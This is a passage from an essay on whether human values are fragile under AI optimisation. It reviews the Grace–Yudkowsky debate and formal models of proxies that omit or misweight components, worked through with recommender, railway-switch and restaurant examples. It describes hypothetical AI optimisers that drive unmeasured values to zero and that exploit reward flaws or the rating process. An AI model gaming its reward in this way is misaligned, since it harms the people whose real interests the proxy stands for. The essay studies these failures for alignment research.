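The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks "fragile" is an odd word for what the thought experiments show. They show that value doesn't survive having one of its components set to zero, which is little evidence about the effect of smaller errors. One could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose doesn't look typical. A child drawing a face from memory may well forget the nose, but machine learning systems trained on photographs hardly ever do. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo on a website of computer-generated faces, but she found almost none there that were blatantly misshapen.

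She argues that forgetting boredom is the mistake of a person writing down human values from memory, which she guesses seemed closer to the plan in 2009. Because AI systems now learn from large amounts of data, she expects their errors to be milder. She also asks what a disastrous near miss would look like. Would the machine have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy? She says she can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic.

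This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's own examples. Boredom is one of the best documented human traits. People complain about it, leave jobs because of it and pay to escape it, so a system that learned values from human behaviour would miss it only if it were very badly trained.

But the face generator draws noses because the training photographs contain them. If everyone in those photographs had been wearing a surgical mask, the model would produce convincing faces with no visible nose or mouth, and another million such photographs would only make it better at drawing masks. Grace notes that the distance between the learned values and the true ones shrinks with more data. That is true of errors caused by having too few examples, but more data doesn't help with a component that none of the examples record.

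Concern for the welfare of digital beings might be one such missing value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future with vast numbers of digital beings, which people own and treat however they wish, as they do software today. Even if such beings can fare well or badly, a learner trained on how people have treated software so far would learn to give their welfare no weight.

Grace also argues that human values vary and that people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. A future run by a machine whose values fall within the human range should therefore be no worse, on average, than one run by other humans. This seems fair as a comparison between machines and people, but a value that all humans lack would be missing from both futures, so both could be equally terrible.

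In an earlier post, she suggested that even a handwritten description might get close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, instead of the hour that one writer spends in the thought experiments. The description would still omit anything that none of the hundred could see.

*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky wrote shortly before the 2009 essay, describes a case between deleting a value and getting its weight slightly wrong. He imagines aliens who get bored but have a narrower idea of sameness than ours. They count a video game as new if its pixels are a slightly different shade. Novelty has a weight in their value function, perhaps a large one, but they still spend their existence doing what a human would call the same thing. This partly provides the example Grace asked for, though she could reasonably reply that a system trained on human boredom would learn that a change of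 shade doesn't relieve it.

### Whether boredom would return as a means

A different reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody needs to specify boredom, because any capable mind will develop it. On this view, boredom evolved in humans because it was useful. An agent that never tires of one approach gets stuck, and an agent that wants to do science or build spaceships has to try new things. A gold-mining machine might never tire of digging, but it would soon give up a line of research that led to no gold.

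Yudkowsky anticipates the objection in the 2009 essay and answers it at length in *In Praise of Boredom*. His answer rests on what AI researchers call the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. Time spent looking for a better method is time not spent using the best one found so far, so looking is worthwhile only while there is enough left to find. He describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Early on, it devotes much of its effort to finding better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As the improvements become smaller, it spends less time thinking, and eventually it only repeats the best method it knows.

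A mind that wants to maximize good experiences would also end up repeating one experience. If it searched for a thousand years and then replayed its best find for a billion years, searching would take up about a millionth of its time. It would stop searching once it expected to lose more good experience than it gained by continuing, even if it wasn't certain that it had found the best possible experience.

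Human boredom may have evolved because it made us explore, but we now want a small, steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even when it doesn't make us better at anything. A reader commenting on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted this because many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way for years, but few of those people would accept repeating the same afternoon forever.

Yudkowsky's answer seems right for a mind in a stable world. In a world that keeps changing, old methods stop working and the search has to start again, so some variety would last. But it would be variety that helps with the task, such as new ways of digging for gold, and there is no reason it should include new music. In terms of the town example, variety would rise with the score as long as searching helped, and after that the two would no longer rise together.

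A more recent argument also treats variety as a means, but to something that never runs out. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for treating variety as an end in itself, and calls it the condition under which value comes into being. People develop more when they live among different kinds of people and meet new challenges. If so, a mind that cared about human development would need to keep the world varied permanently, even if it gave variety no weight of its own. This is a better repair than exploration, but it works only if the mind values development.

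### How to measure a slight error

Deleting one of a value function's 100 components makes it 1% wrong by a count of components, but it may be completely wrong judged by the outcome it leads to. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who took part in the debate over Grace's earlier post, argued that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone says how to measure distance. Two value functions may seem close to a person but be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, or be close in that representation but differ disastrously to a person. Wentworth granted that value might not be very fragile by the human sense of closeness. But he worried that nobody knows how to write that sense down, and he thought value is fragile by many of the measures that are easy to write down.

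A natural reply is that machine learning is good at picking up similarities that nobody can define, as it does with images. Wentworth answered that a network can become excellent at predicting images without grouping them as people do, and that with values we would have no way to check whether it did. They disagreed largely because his critic was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something people could verify in advance. Similarly, an engineer designing the world's largest bridge wants simulations as well as the good record of smaller bridges.

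The distance of each value function from the truth is not enough to determine what a group's average will be. In the example of the hundred specifications, each specification is equally far from the truth whether the omissions differ or are the same, but the two averages are very different.

The best general argument Carlsmith knows of for the broader fragility claim also concerns distance. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong value function and the true one tend to favour the same things. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two functions may be unrelated and the top scorer on the wrong one might be no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the two functions stop agreeing, which is a question for the formal models of near-correct functions. He also notes that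 it seems to prove too much. People's values differ slightly as well, so the same reasoning would make almost any human's ideal future worthless to almost any other human. He doubts that, and thinks the ideal futures of a great many people would be far better than a universe of paperclips.

### Who steers, and who would notice

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the same debate and concluded that its participants were partly arguing about different things. He defines fragility as how much the value of an outcome changes when the motives of whoever controls it change, which depends on how that control works. The same flawed value function may do great harm in a system that maximizes its score and much less in one built to optimize mildly. People who expect a single AI to take control quickly will tend to call value fragile, and people who expect many systems that humans keep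 correcting will tend to deny it, though the two groups may not disagree about values at all.

Turner also tried to fill a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If nobody steers the future towards human values, it will not be optimized for them, but that alone does not explain why it would be nearly worthless. Turner suggests that a decent world takes resources, and that the same resources are useful for most other purposes.

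Grace relies heavily on correction. She argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, what matters is whether people can fix errors in the systems' values faster than that influence grows. With a shared omission, it also matters who does the fixing. If the planners had built their dull town, its residents would have become bored and said so, even though no planner had thought of variety. The planners therefore have a strong reason to build one town and hear from its residents before building a thousand.

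Yudkowsky's three minds produce worlds where this kind of correction would fail. If the replay is exact, the person reliving the perfect moment doesn't remember the previous time. The person with the imaginary discovery is delighted with it. In the world without experience, there is nobody to object. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn more generally that a future could lose most of its potential value while its inhabitants remain perfectly contented.

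### How often one omission is decisive

Anyone who agrees that the replayed universe would be close to worthless has reason to accept that a value function can be almost complete and still have a terrible optimum. One clear example is enough to establish this, so no experiment is needed. However, someone who sees nothing wrong with the replay has no reason to be persuaded.

The examples don't show how common such omissions are, because Yudkowsky picked them for being striking, and nobody has drawn up a list of human values and deleted them one at a time. A future without the taste for spicy food would presumably still be a good one. *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that even Yudkowsky expects few values to be decisive. It calls listing the most important human qualities a fool's errand, but names sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says we might want to be friends with aliens who had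 evolved just a few such things. If three components in 100 were decisive and people forgot components at random, a shared omission would remove a decisive one 3% of the time. If value is a product, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, all 100 are decisive. People also don't forget at random, and the values they are most likely to leave out could be more or less important than average.

These cases are also difficult to use as evidence about shared omissions, because a writer can only remove a value they can name, and the story works only on readers who hold that value too. Anyone who recoils from the endless replay has boredom among their own values, so boredom is not missing from everyone's. If a value were missing from every human value function, a story about a world without it would disturb no one. Examples of shared omissions have to come from history, where later generations can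 sometimes name what an earlier one left out.

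## Formal models of optimising a value function with a missing component

The planners who forgot variety and Yudkowsky's mind without boredom each had one component missing, but the planners lost two points out of eighteen, while the mind may have lost nearly everything. The difference depends on what resources the components compete for, how low each component can fall, and what an optimiser does to those it ignores.

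In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a model that answers these questions. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. He did want gold, but his wish left out food. They don't think more careful wishing would solve the problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) had already compared the goals given to AI systems with incomplete contracts between people.

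### The model

A human wants to improve the world but can act on it only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each component the human cares about, and its true value rises whenever one component rises and the rest stay the same. Raising any component takes resources, and a state is feasible only if the resources it requires are within a limit. Each component also has a lower bound.

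The human gives the robot a subset proxy, which increases when any component it includes increases and ignores the others. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about which steps it takes, so their results don't depend on a particular optimisation method.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. In the simulation, true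 value rose, levelled off and then fell. The same happened when the system maximised any other pair of components.

The paper doesn't give lower bounds for this example, so here they are all set at zero. If the system starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, the true value is 18 and the proxy is 6. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, it might pass through a state with 5 of everything. The true value there is 20, the highest possible, but the proxy is only 10 and can still go up. The system therefore continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which leaves a true value of 14.1.

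### Why omitted components fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted component is at its lower bound there.

To see why, suppose the system has settled on a state where well-being is still above zero. Lowering well-being slightly reduces the cost of the state without changing the proxy score, because the proxy omits well-being. The lower cost leaves room to increase revenue slightly. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the original state can't have been the proxy's optimum. The same argument works for any omitted component that is above its lower bound.

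The system will give up any amount of well-being for even the smallest gain in revenue, so it can destroy well-being without being hostile to it. Neth describes a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. Making a paper original takes time that could go into writing another one, so the department ends up flooding the journals with variations of the same paper.

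This theorem alone doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that state may even be optimal. The theorem also applies only to the end of the process. As Neth notes, we can't say how soon the decline will come without further assumptions about the route to the final state.

### Averaging several incomplete proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study one human with one proxy, and leave the combination of several people's preferences to future work. Their first theorem extends easily to averages. If several subset proxies each increase with the components they include, their average is also a subset proxy, and it increases with every component that at least one of them includes. Optimising the average therefore drives any component that they all omit to its lower bound, as optimising a single proxy would.

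The table applies this to the recommender, again with lower bounds of zero. These are calculations from the example, not results in the paper. AB stands for the proxy A + B, and so on.

| Value function optimised | A, B, C, D at its optimum | True value |
|---|---|---|
| True value function | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| AB alone | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Average of AB, BC and AC | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
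| Average of AB and CD | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Average of AB, BC and CD | 3.2, 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 | 19.0 |

Averaging AB, BC and AC reaches 17.3, compared with 14.1 for each proxy alone. Well-being is still zero because none of the three includes it. Adding a thousand more designers who care only about A, B and C can't improve on 17.3, the most that any feasible state without well-being is worth. Two designers who choose AB and CD reach the true optimum because together they cover all four components.

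The last group in the table also covers every component, but it weights engagement and diversity twice as heavily as the other two. Its average is what Cross and colleagues call a tradeoff proxy, which omits no component but weights them wrongly. Using it here loses one point.

The average includes every component found in any input if all the weights are positive, but weights with opposite signs can cancel. If one designer gives diversity a weight of 1 and another gives it −1, their average gives it a weight of 0, so the group's value function omits a component that neither designer left out.

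In the recommender, AB, BC and AC all omit well-being. At the optimum of their average, raising well-being from 0 to 1 would lower the other three components by less than 0.1 in total. The system still wouldn't make this trade, because well-being adds nothing to its score.

Neth notes that machine learning researchers sometimes use a set of proxies and check that a system does well on all of them. The set can still miss features that matter if nobody can measure them.

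### When the loss has no limit

A recommender that ends at 14.1 out of 20 is disappointing but not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns the states that are within the budget and reach a given level of true value, ignoring the lower bounds for now. It requires that, whatever the level, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or bring true value below that level. This tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of a component adds less true value for the resources it takes.

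If Compactness holds, fully optimising any subset proxy will push true value below any given level, provided the lower bounds let an omitted component fall far enough. Under the same theorem, if Compactness fails, at least one subset proxy does not have this problem.

The proof extends the argument about trading well-being for revenue. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u, the chosen level. If the lower bound leaves room to reduce an omitted component in that state, we can use the freed resources to increase an included one. The result is a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so the proxy's optimum must be worth less than u.

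The recommender can't illustrate this theorem, which requires resource use to keep falling as a component falls. The recommender's budget is a limit on the sum of squares, and the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system would therefore stop at zero even if well-being could go lower.

### Happiness and beauty

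Neth gives a simpler example that does meet the requirement. Suppose we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Each further unit of happiness or beauty uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose we optimise for happiness alone. We end up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value can fall or rise as a result, depending on where we started. It falls from 6 to 4.25 if we had 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if we had 2 units of each.

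Neth uses the second starting point to argue that Compactness is too weak to explain when proxies fail. The example satisfies Compactness, yet optimising for happiness improves things because the lower bound on beauty prevents a worse result. The theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted component can fall far enough, which may not be possible in practice.

If beauty could fall as low as −10, optimising for happiness would push it to that limit, and true value would end at about −5.7. Losing those ten units of beauty would add only 0.07 to happiness. If beauty could fall to −100, true value would end at about −95.7, with almost no further gain in happiness.

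Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any value function with a worst possible score. If true value can't go below some level, then every feasible state reaches that level. Components can fall without limit while a state stays feasible, so the set of feasible states is unbounded and Compactness fails. Neth shows this is unreasonable by putting x + y through an S-shaped function that compresses every total into the range from 0 to 1. The compressed function ranks the states in the same order, and optimising for happiness still leads to the same corner.

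On the compressed scale, a loss can also be nearly total without being unlimited. The state with 3 units each of happiness and beauty is worth about 0.998. Optimising for happiness lowers this to 0.986 if beauty cannot fall below zero, but to 0.003 if beauty can fall to −10.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. The milder one, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted component above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy pushes all the omitted components to their lower bounds, so it can't reach a best state when this condition holds. The happiness example satisfies the condition because its best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

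To motivate the condition, Neth imagines the components as people bargaining over a fixed pool of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. The best settlement for everyone is unlikely to leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

Omitting a component can still be harmless. In Neth's earlier example of two equally priced goods, the best plan spends nothing on the one worth half as much. With a budget of 5 and lower bounds of zero, leaving that good out still gives the best possible total value of 10, while leaving out the more valuable good gives 5. If the omitted good could fall to −10, the totals would be 20 and −5 respectively. Compactness fails in this example, but only one of the two omissions is safe.

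Under Minimal Balance, optimising the proxy always misses the best possible state but might still improve on the present one. Under Actual Balance, fully optimising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds if some omitted component is currently above its lower bound and every feasible state where that component is at its lower bound is worse than the present state. In the happiness example, no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the condition holds if we start with 3 units of each but not if we start with 2.

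Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded and there is often a reason for the way things are. This argument seems more convincing for a society that works reasonably well than for one in ruins, where there may be little left to lose.

Proxy optimisation can also do harm when Actual Balance fails. Suppose the recommender starts with 4 of each component, worth 16. Losing only diversity, or only well-being, could still leave a state worth 17.3, so Actual Balance fails for the proxy AB. But optimising AB removes both, and true value falls to 14.1. If the designers instead optimise the average of AB, BC and AC, true value rises to 17.3, even though all three proxies omit well-being. From the earlier starting point, worth 18, optimising the same average would have lowered true value.

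Neth distinguishes these comparisons by defining two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the one the proxy leads to, so it is negative if the proxy improves things. For the recommender, averaging the three proxies cuts the ideal loss from 5.9 to 2.7. This 2.7 is also the most true value it would be worth giving up to find out about well-being and include it.

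Both conditions have the advantage of needing less precise facts about value. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Someone who doubts that goodness comes in exact quantities can still accept either.

### Catastrophe when value is bounded

Both conditions guarantee a loss, but the loss may be small. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look for conditions that guarantee a catastrophe even though every outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. Their model covers any proxy that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, including one with a missing component.

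One way to define catastrophe is to compare acting at random with pursuing a random goal. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

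They then prove that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about true value to keep a highly capable optimiser above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, and the second reflects how many safe outcomes the proxy must identify before one of them is likely to be achievable. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

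If a hundred reward functions all come from the same record of people's choices, their average can't contain more information about true value than that record does. The same limit applies to the verdict of jurors who share one body of evidence.

The estimate of terabytes depends heavily on how much an AI system can learn about one outcome from another. The main theorem assumes it can learn nothing this way, while a second version assumes it can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's values seem more orderly than either version assumes. Somebody who learns that blackouts are bad has learned something about a vast number of possible futures, so a safe proxy may need far less information than the theorem implies. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, where an AI system exploits a flaw in its reward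 function, have been benign.

### When an omission is harmless, costly or catastrophic

The harmless cases include those where Minimal Balance fails because the omitted component would receive no resources in the best state. An omission may also do little harm if the missing component is physically tied to one that the proxy includes, as variety was to comfort in the town with the busy high street. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility because it always allows an optimiser to lower one component while holding the others fixed.

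Such a tie has to hold under optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. Neth suggests that the first theorem helps explain why correlations so often break down. If the two components compete for resources at all, the optimiser gains by breaking the tie between them.

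Some components can be preserved without sacrificing others. If the recommender could choose between two equally profitable layouts, one of them better for users' well-being, a proxy that omitted well-being would score them equally. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards determine behaviour, proves that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the choice from one to another. If the proxy averaged the values of a thousand designers, one designer who cared about well-being could therefore be enough to make it favour the better layout.

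An omission is harmful when the missing component competes for resources and the present state already contains a valuable amount of it. How far the component can fall then limits the loss. Biology, law or the optimiser's limited reach may stop the fall early, and Neth notes that lack of control might prevent a proxy from doing its full damage. Somebody may also revise the proxy or stop the process before it finishes.

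Omitting a component is catastrophic only if the component's lowest reachable level would ruin everything else and the optimiser is powerful enough to push it that low. That level doesn't have to be infinitely bad. When the town's value was the product of its comfort, freedom and variety, the value couldn't fall below zero, but planners who ignored variety still reduced it to zero.

People who all share an omission can't easily tell which of these cases they are in. To check Actual Balance, they would have to ask how bad the world would be without a component they haven't thought of. They may, however, be able to judge how far their optimiser can move the world from its present state. The smaller that distance, the less an unknown component can fall.

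## Formal models of optimising a complete but slightly wrong value function

Suppose the recommender's designers learn about well-being, add it to their value function and somehow confirm that nothing else is missing. Their weights would still be estimates, and the function might misjudge a few unusual states. Cross and colleagues ask whether such a function is safe to give to a powerful optimiser. They consider three versions of the question, and in each, a function can pass a demanding test and still lead to a terrible outcome.

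### What makes a value function catastrophic

In this model, researchers train an agent whose value function they cannot make identical to the human one. They can only test whether the two are similar enough. If the agent passes, they deploy it, and its power to optimise may then grow without limit.

The model starts with the probability of each state of the world before the agent acts. Optimising moves probability towards the states that the agent scores highly. An agent with no power leaves the probabilities unchanged. More power never lowers the agent's expected score, and as power grows without bound, practically all the probability ends up on states at or near the agent's highest score. One such optimiser multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(kg), where g is the agent's score for the state and k is the agent's power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

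The agent's value function is catastrophic if this process drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends up at or below some chosen level. Both definitions require the result to follow for every initial set of probabilities and every kind of optimiser, so a function that ruins the world under some optimisers and improves it under others does not qualify.

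### One mistake among four states

An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. It can let both go straight, turn either one, or turn both, in which case they crash.

| Switch settings | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

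Scores run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. The agent scores three of the four states correctly, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so with enough power it will crash them. The paper's test limits the share of states on which the agent and humans may disagree, and this agent passes if the limit is a quarter or more.

The same construction works in any finite world where humans prefer some states to others but consider none perfect. The state they like least is given a perfect score of 1, and the other scores stay the same. Only a test that permits no disagreement at all will exclude every catastrophic function. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, and an agent could score all but one of them correctly and still choose the worst.

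A value function is harder to get catastrophically wrong when people would be delighted with many different outcomes. If humans score some states at a perfect 1 and use at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic function must underrate all the perfect states as well as overrate the worst. Had the humans given 1 to both trains going straight, the agent's mistake about the crash would only have produced a tie. An agent that breaks the tie by tossing a coin would still crash the trains half the time. Its function doesn't count as catastrophic only because some other optimiser would break the tie the right way.

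### A spike too narrow to find

Most quantities vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues next describe a state by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Value functions are now continuous, so changing the score of one state also changes the scores of its neighbours. The test draws states at random and requires that the agent and humans rarely disagree by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic value function passes this test, however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted disagreements.

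The construction of such a function starts with the human value function and its worst state. The function is trimmed slightly at the top and bottom, so that nothing scores quite 1 or 0. The test does not detect this if the trimming stays within the tolerance. A narrow spike is then added that rises to exactly 1 at the worst state, and a second spike, down to 0 at some other state, keeps the function's range the same as the human one. The worst state is now the only one with a perfect score, so an optimiser will converge on it. Narrowing the spikes makes them harder to find without changing their height. If together they cover a millionth of the states the test draws from, a test of ten thousand random states has about a 1% chance of hitting either.

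Testers who knew where the worst state was could check it directly. That would rule out total catastrophe, but the spike could instead be at a nearby state whose value is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

This proves that catastrophic functions exist but doesn't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues themselves call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test the most natural functions would serve people well. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function. Learned functions seem to lean towards simplicity, which might make a lone spike at the worst possible place less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

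The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an even simpler example. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct value function changes its description by about one bit, but makes its optimum the worst possible outcome. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects. It predicts that a non-trivial share of the approximations an AI system might really end up with would be catastrophic, and that a non-trivial share would be fine.

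### Close in most states, or close in all of them

A short calculation seems to point the other way. Suppose a proxy is never off by more than some amount e, in any state. Let x be the truly best state and y the one that the proxy scores highest. At worst, the proxy underrates x by e and overrates y by e. Since it still scores y at least as high as x, the true value of y can be at most 2e below that of x. With u for the true value function and v for the proxy,

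u(y) ≥ v(y) − e ≥ v(x) − e ≥ u(x) − 2e.

No optimiser, however powerful, can lose more than 2e by maximising this proxy.

If the railway agent's scores were all within 0.1 of the human ones, it might give 0.8 to each of the first two settings and so choose the one worth 0.7 instead of the one worth 0.9, losing 0.2, the most the bound allows. It could never choose the crash, which it would score at 0.1 at most. The crash becomes a possible choice only if errors can reach 0.45.

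This does not contradict the theorems about spikes, because the two kinds of result measure closeness differently. Cross and colleagues' tests limit how many states the agent gets badly wrong, but not how wrong it is about those states. The 2e bound depends on e, the largest error in any state. The agent in the table is exactly right in three states and off by 1 in the fourth, so e is 1 and the bound allows a loss of up to 2, which is more than the whole scale. Wentworth's complaint about unspecified measures of distance applies here, since the same function is close to correct by one reasonable measure and far from it by another.

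The second measure is the more reliable guide for anyone who plans to optimise. An optimiser selects states for their high scores rather than at random, and states whose value is grossly overestimated have high scores.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about AI systems trained on human feedback, draws the practical conclusion that a reward model can be slightly wrong as long as it is roughly right everywhere. One speaker, who has doubts, tried at twenty to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards lighter, quicker books. The bound didn't apply to this case, even though it seems to show a rough measure failing in familiar territory. The bound requires the measure to be close in all states, and this one scored a quick read well above a slow one that the reader valued more.

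"Everywhere" is slightly too strong, because the dialogue mentions an exception for states that both functions score very low. The railway agent could score the crash at 0.3 or at minus fifty and still never choose it. An error in a bad state's score matters only if it lifts that score above the best state's. Large errors may also be tolerable if real differences in value are larger still. When errors are independent of true value, and extreme values are much more common than extreme errors, a very high score is more likely to come from high true value than from a large error.

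The speakers also disagree about how likely a learned function is to go badly wrong somewhere. One suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might settle every question that matters. This speaker wouldn't mind if the examples left open whether people should be biological or run on computers. But the examples would have to settle whether anybody is conscious, since a world of people who only go through the motions of having fun would be horrifying. The other speaker thinks that a system that really aimed at the learned concept of happiness might turn out all right, but that heavy training on human ratings would make the system aim at the rating process instead, including the raters' regular mistakes.

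### Spikes in an average

Averaging can turn functions that are right in most states into one that is nearly right in all of them. Suppose one of ten input functions gives the railway crash a score of 1 and the other nine correctly give it 0. The average is 0.1, so the error at that state falls from 1 to 0.1 and the 2e bound limits the loss to 0.2. The actual loss is zero, because the optimiser still chooses to let both trains go straight, which scores 0.9. Averaging also keeps the error small in a larger world if each of the ten wrongly scores a different worthless state at 1, since no state's average is then more than 0.1 too high. If all ten score the crash at 1, the average is still 1 and the trains still crash.

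How many inputs must share the spike before it does harm depends on how good the alternatives are. At the junction, nine of the ten would have to share it for the crash to tie for first place. If the best available setting were worth only 0.3, four would be enough for the crash to win. The cap on scores also matters, because an input that could score the crash at 10 would raise the average to 1 on its own, without changing the median. This is jimrandomh's worry about one faulty piece swamping the total.

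Averaging also works well when one input has its sign reversed. If one of ten otherwise perfect inputs is negated, it cancels one of the others, and the average is 0.8 times the true function, which has the same optimum. If five are negated, the average is zero everywhere, and if six are, it is -0.2 times the true function, so its optimum is the worst possible state.

Even independent spikes can coincide if the optimiser searches a large enough space. Suppose each of ten inputs wrongly gives a perfect score to its own random 1% of states. The chance that all ten are wrong about a particular state is 1 in 10²⁰. A junction with 70 switches has about 10²¹ settings, so roughly a dozen of them would wrongly get a perfect score from every input, and a sufficiently powerful optimiser would find one. Adding inputs helps in this case. With twenty, the expected number of such settings is practically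 zero, and the number of inputs needed grows only in proportion to the number of switches. Adding inputs doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

### The right components at the wrong rates

A tradeoff proxy includes every component, unlike Neth's subset proxies, but it can go wrong even without spikes. Cross and colleagues require only that it score a state higher whenever one component rises and the others stay the same.

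Optimising a complete but slightly wrong value function always leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, where no component can rise unless another falls. But Cross and colleagues prove that if the components are bounded, every state on the frontier is the optimum of some tradeoff proxy. A partial catastrophe below a given level is therefore possible exactly when the frontier contains a state that bad.

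In one example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, and it has accurate figures for both. Better ingredients please the customers but leave money for fewer meals. At one extreme of this trade-off, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices customer satisfaction completely. A value function can increase with both meals and satisfaction and still rank this restaurant first, so an owner who checked only that the agent cared about both could end up with it.

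The damage a tradeoff proxy can do depends on how bad the worst state on the frontier is. The proxy can lead to the worst of all feasible states only if that state is on the frontier, meaning that no component could improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but "not terribly natural". In some worlds, such as one where a single state is best on every component, no tradeoff proxy does any harm, but they think such worlds are just as unnatural.

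A proxy that includes every component can still produce a worse result than one that leaves some out. In the recommender example, optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement gives a true value of 14.1 out of 20. Optimising one that includes all four components, but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, gives about 10.3, because nearly everything goes to revenue.

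### When everyone misweights in the same direction

Suppose the true value of a state is 2a + b, but everyone in a group overrates b relative to a, so their aggregate is a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 10, maximising the aggregate means putting everything into b, which gives a true value of 10, half of the 20 available. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, each further unit of one component requires giving up more of the other. Maximising the aggregate then gives about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b, with a true value of 17.9, a fifth less than the possible 22.4.

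Private errors of the same size would do no harm, because they would cancel out in the average. Suppose five people out of ten use weights of 1 and 2, and the other five err equally far the other way, leaving b out altogether with weights of 3 and 0. The average is then 2 and 1, which are the correct weights.

The table shows what happens when some of the ten have the correct weights and all the rest use 1 and 2.

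| Inputs with correct weights | True value if a + b ≤ 10 | True value if a² + b² ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 20 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 22.4 |

At constant cost, the aggregate spends the whole budget on whichever component has more weight, so four correct people don't change the outcome, while six correct it completely. At rising cost, each correct person improves the outcome a little, and a small error in the weights moves the optimum only slightly, as *Formalizing the fragility of values* suggests for convex problems.

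A sudden switch doesn't always lose much value, though. If the true weights were 1.01 and 1, and the aggregate reversed them, it would still put all ten units into the wrong component but lose only 0.1 out of 10.1. This aggregate is never off by more than 0.1 in any feasible state, so the 2e bound limits the loss to 0.2.

Ordinary memory may be enough to make people misweight the same things. A speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes a trip to a theme park where queueing took up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory. If most visitors remember the day this way, their average rating gives the queues too little weight, and a park designed to maximise that rating would have excellent rides but leave visitors with terrible waits.

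### How extreme the optimisation has to be

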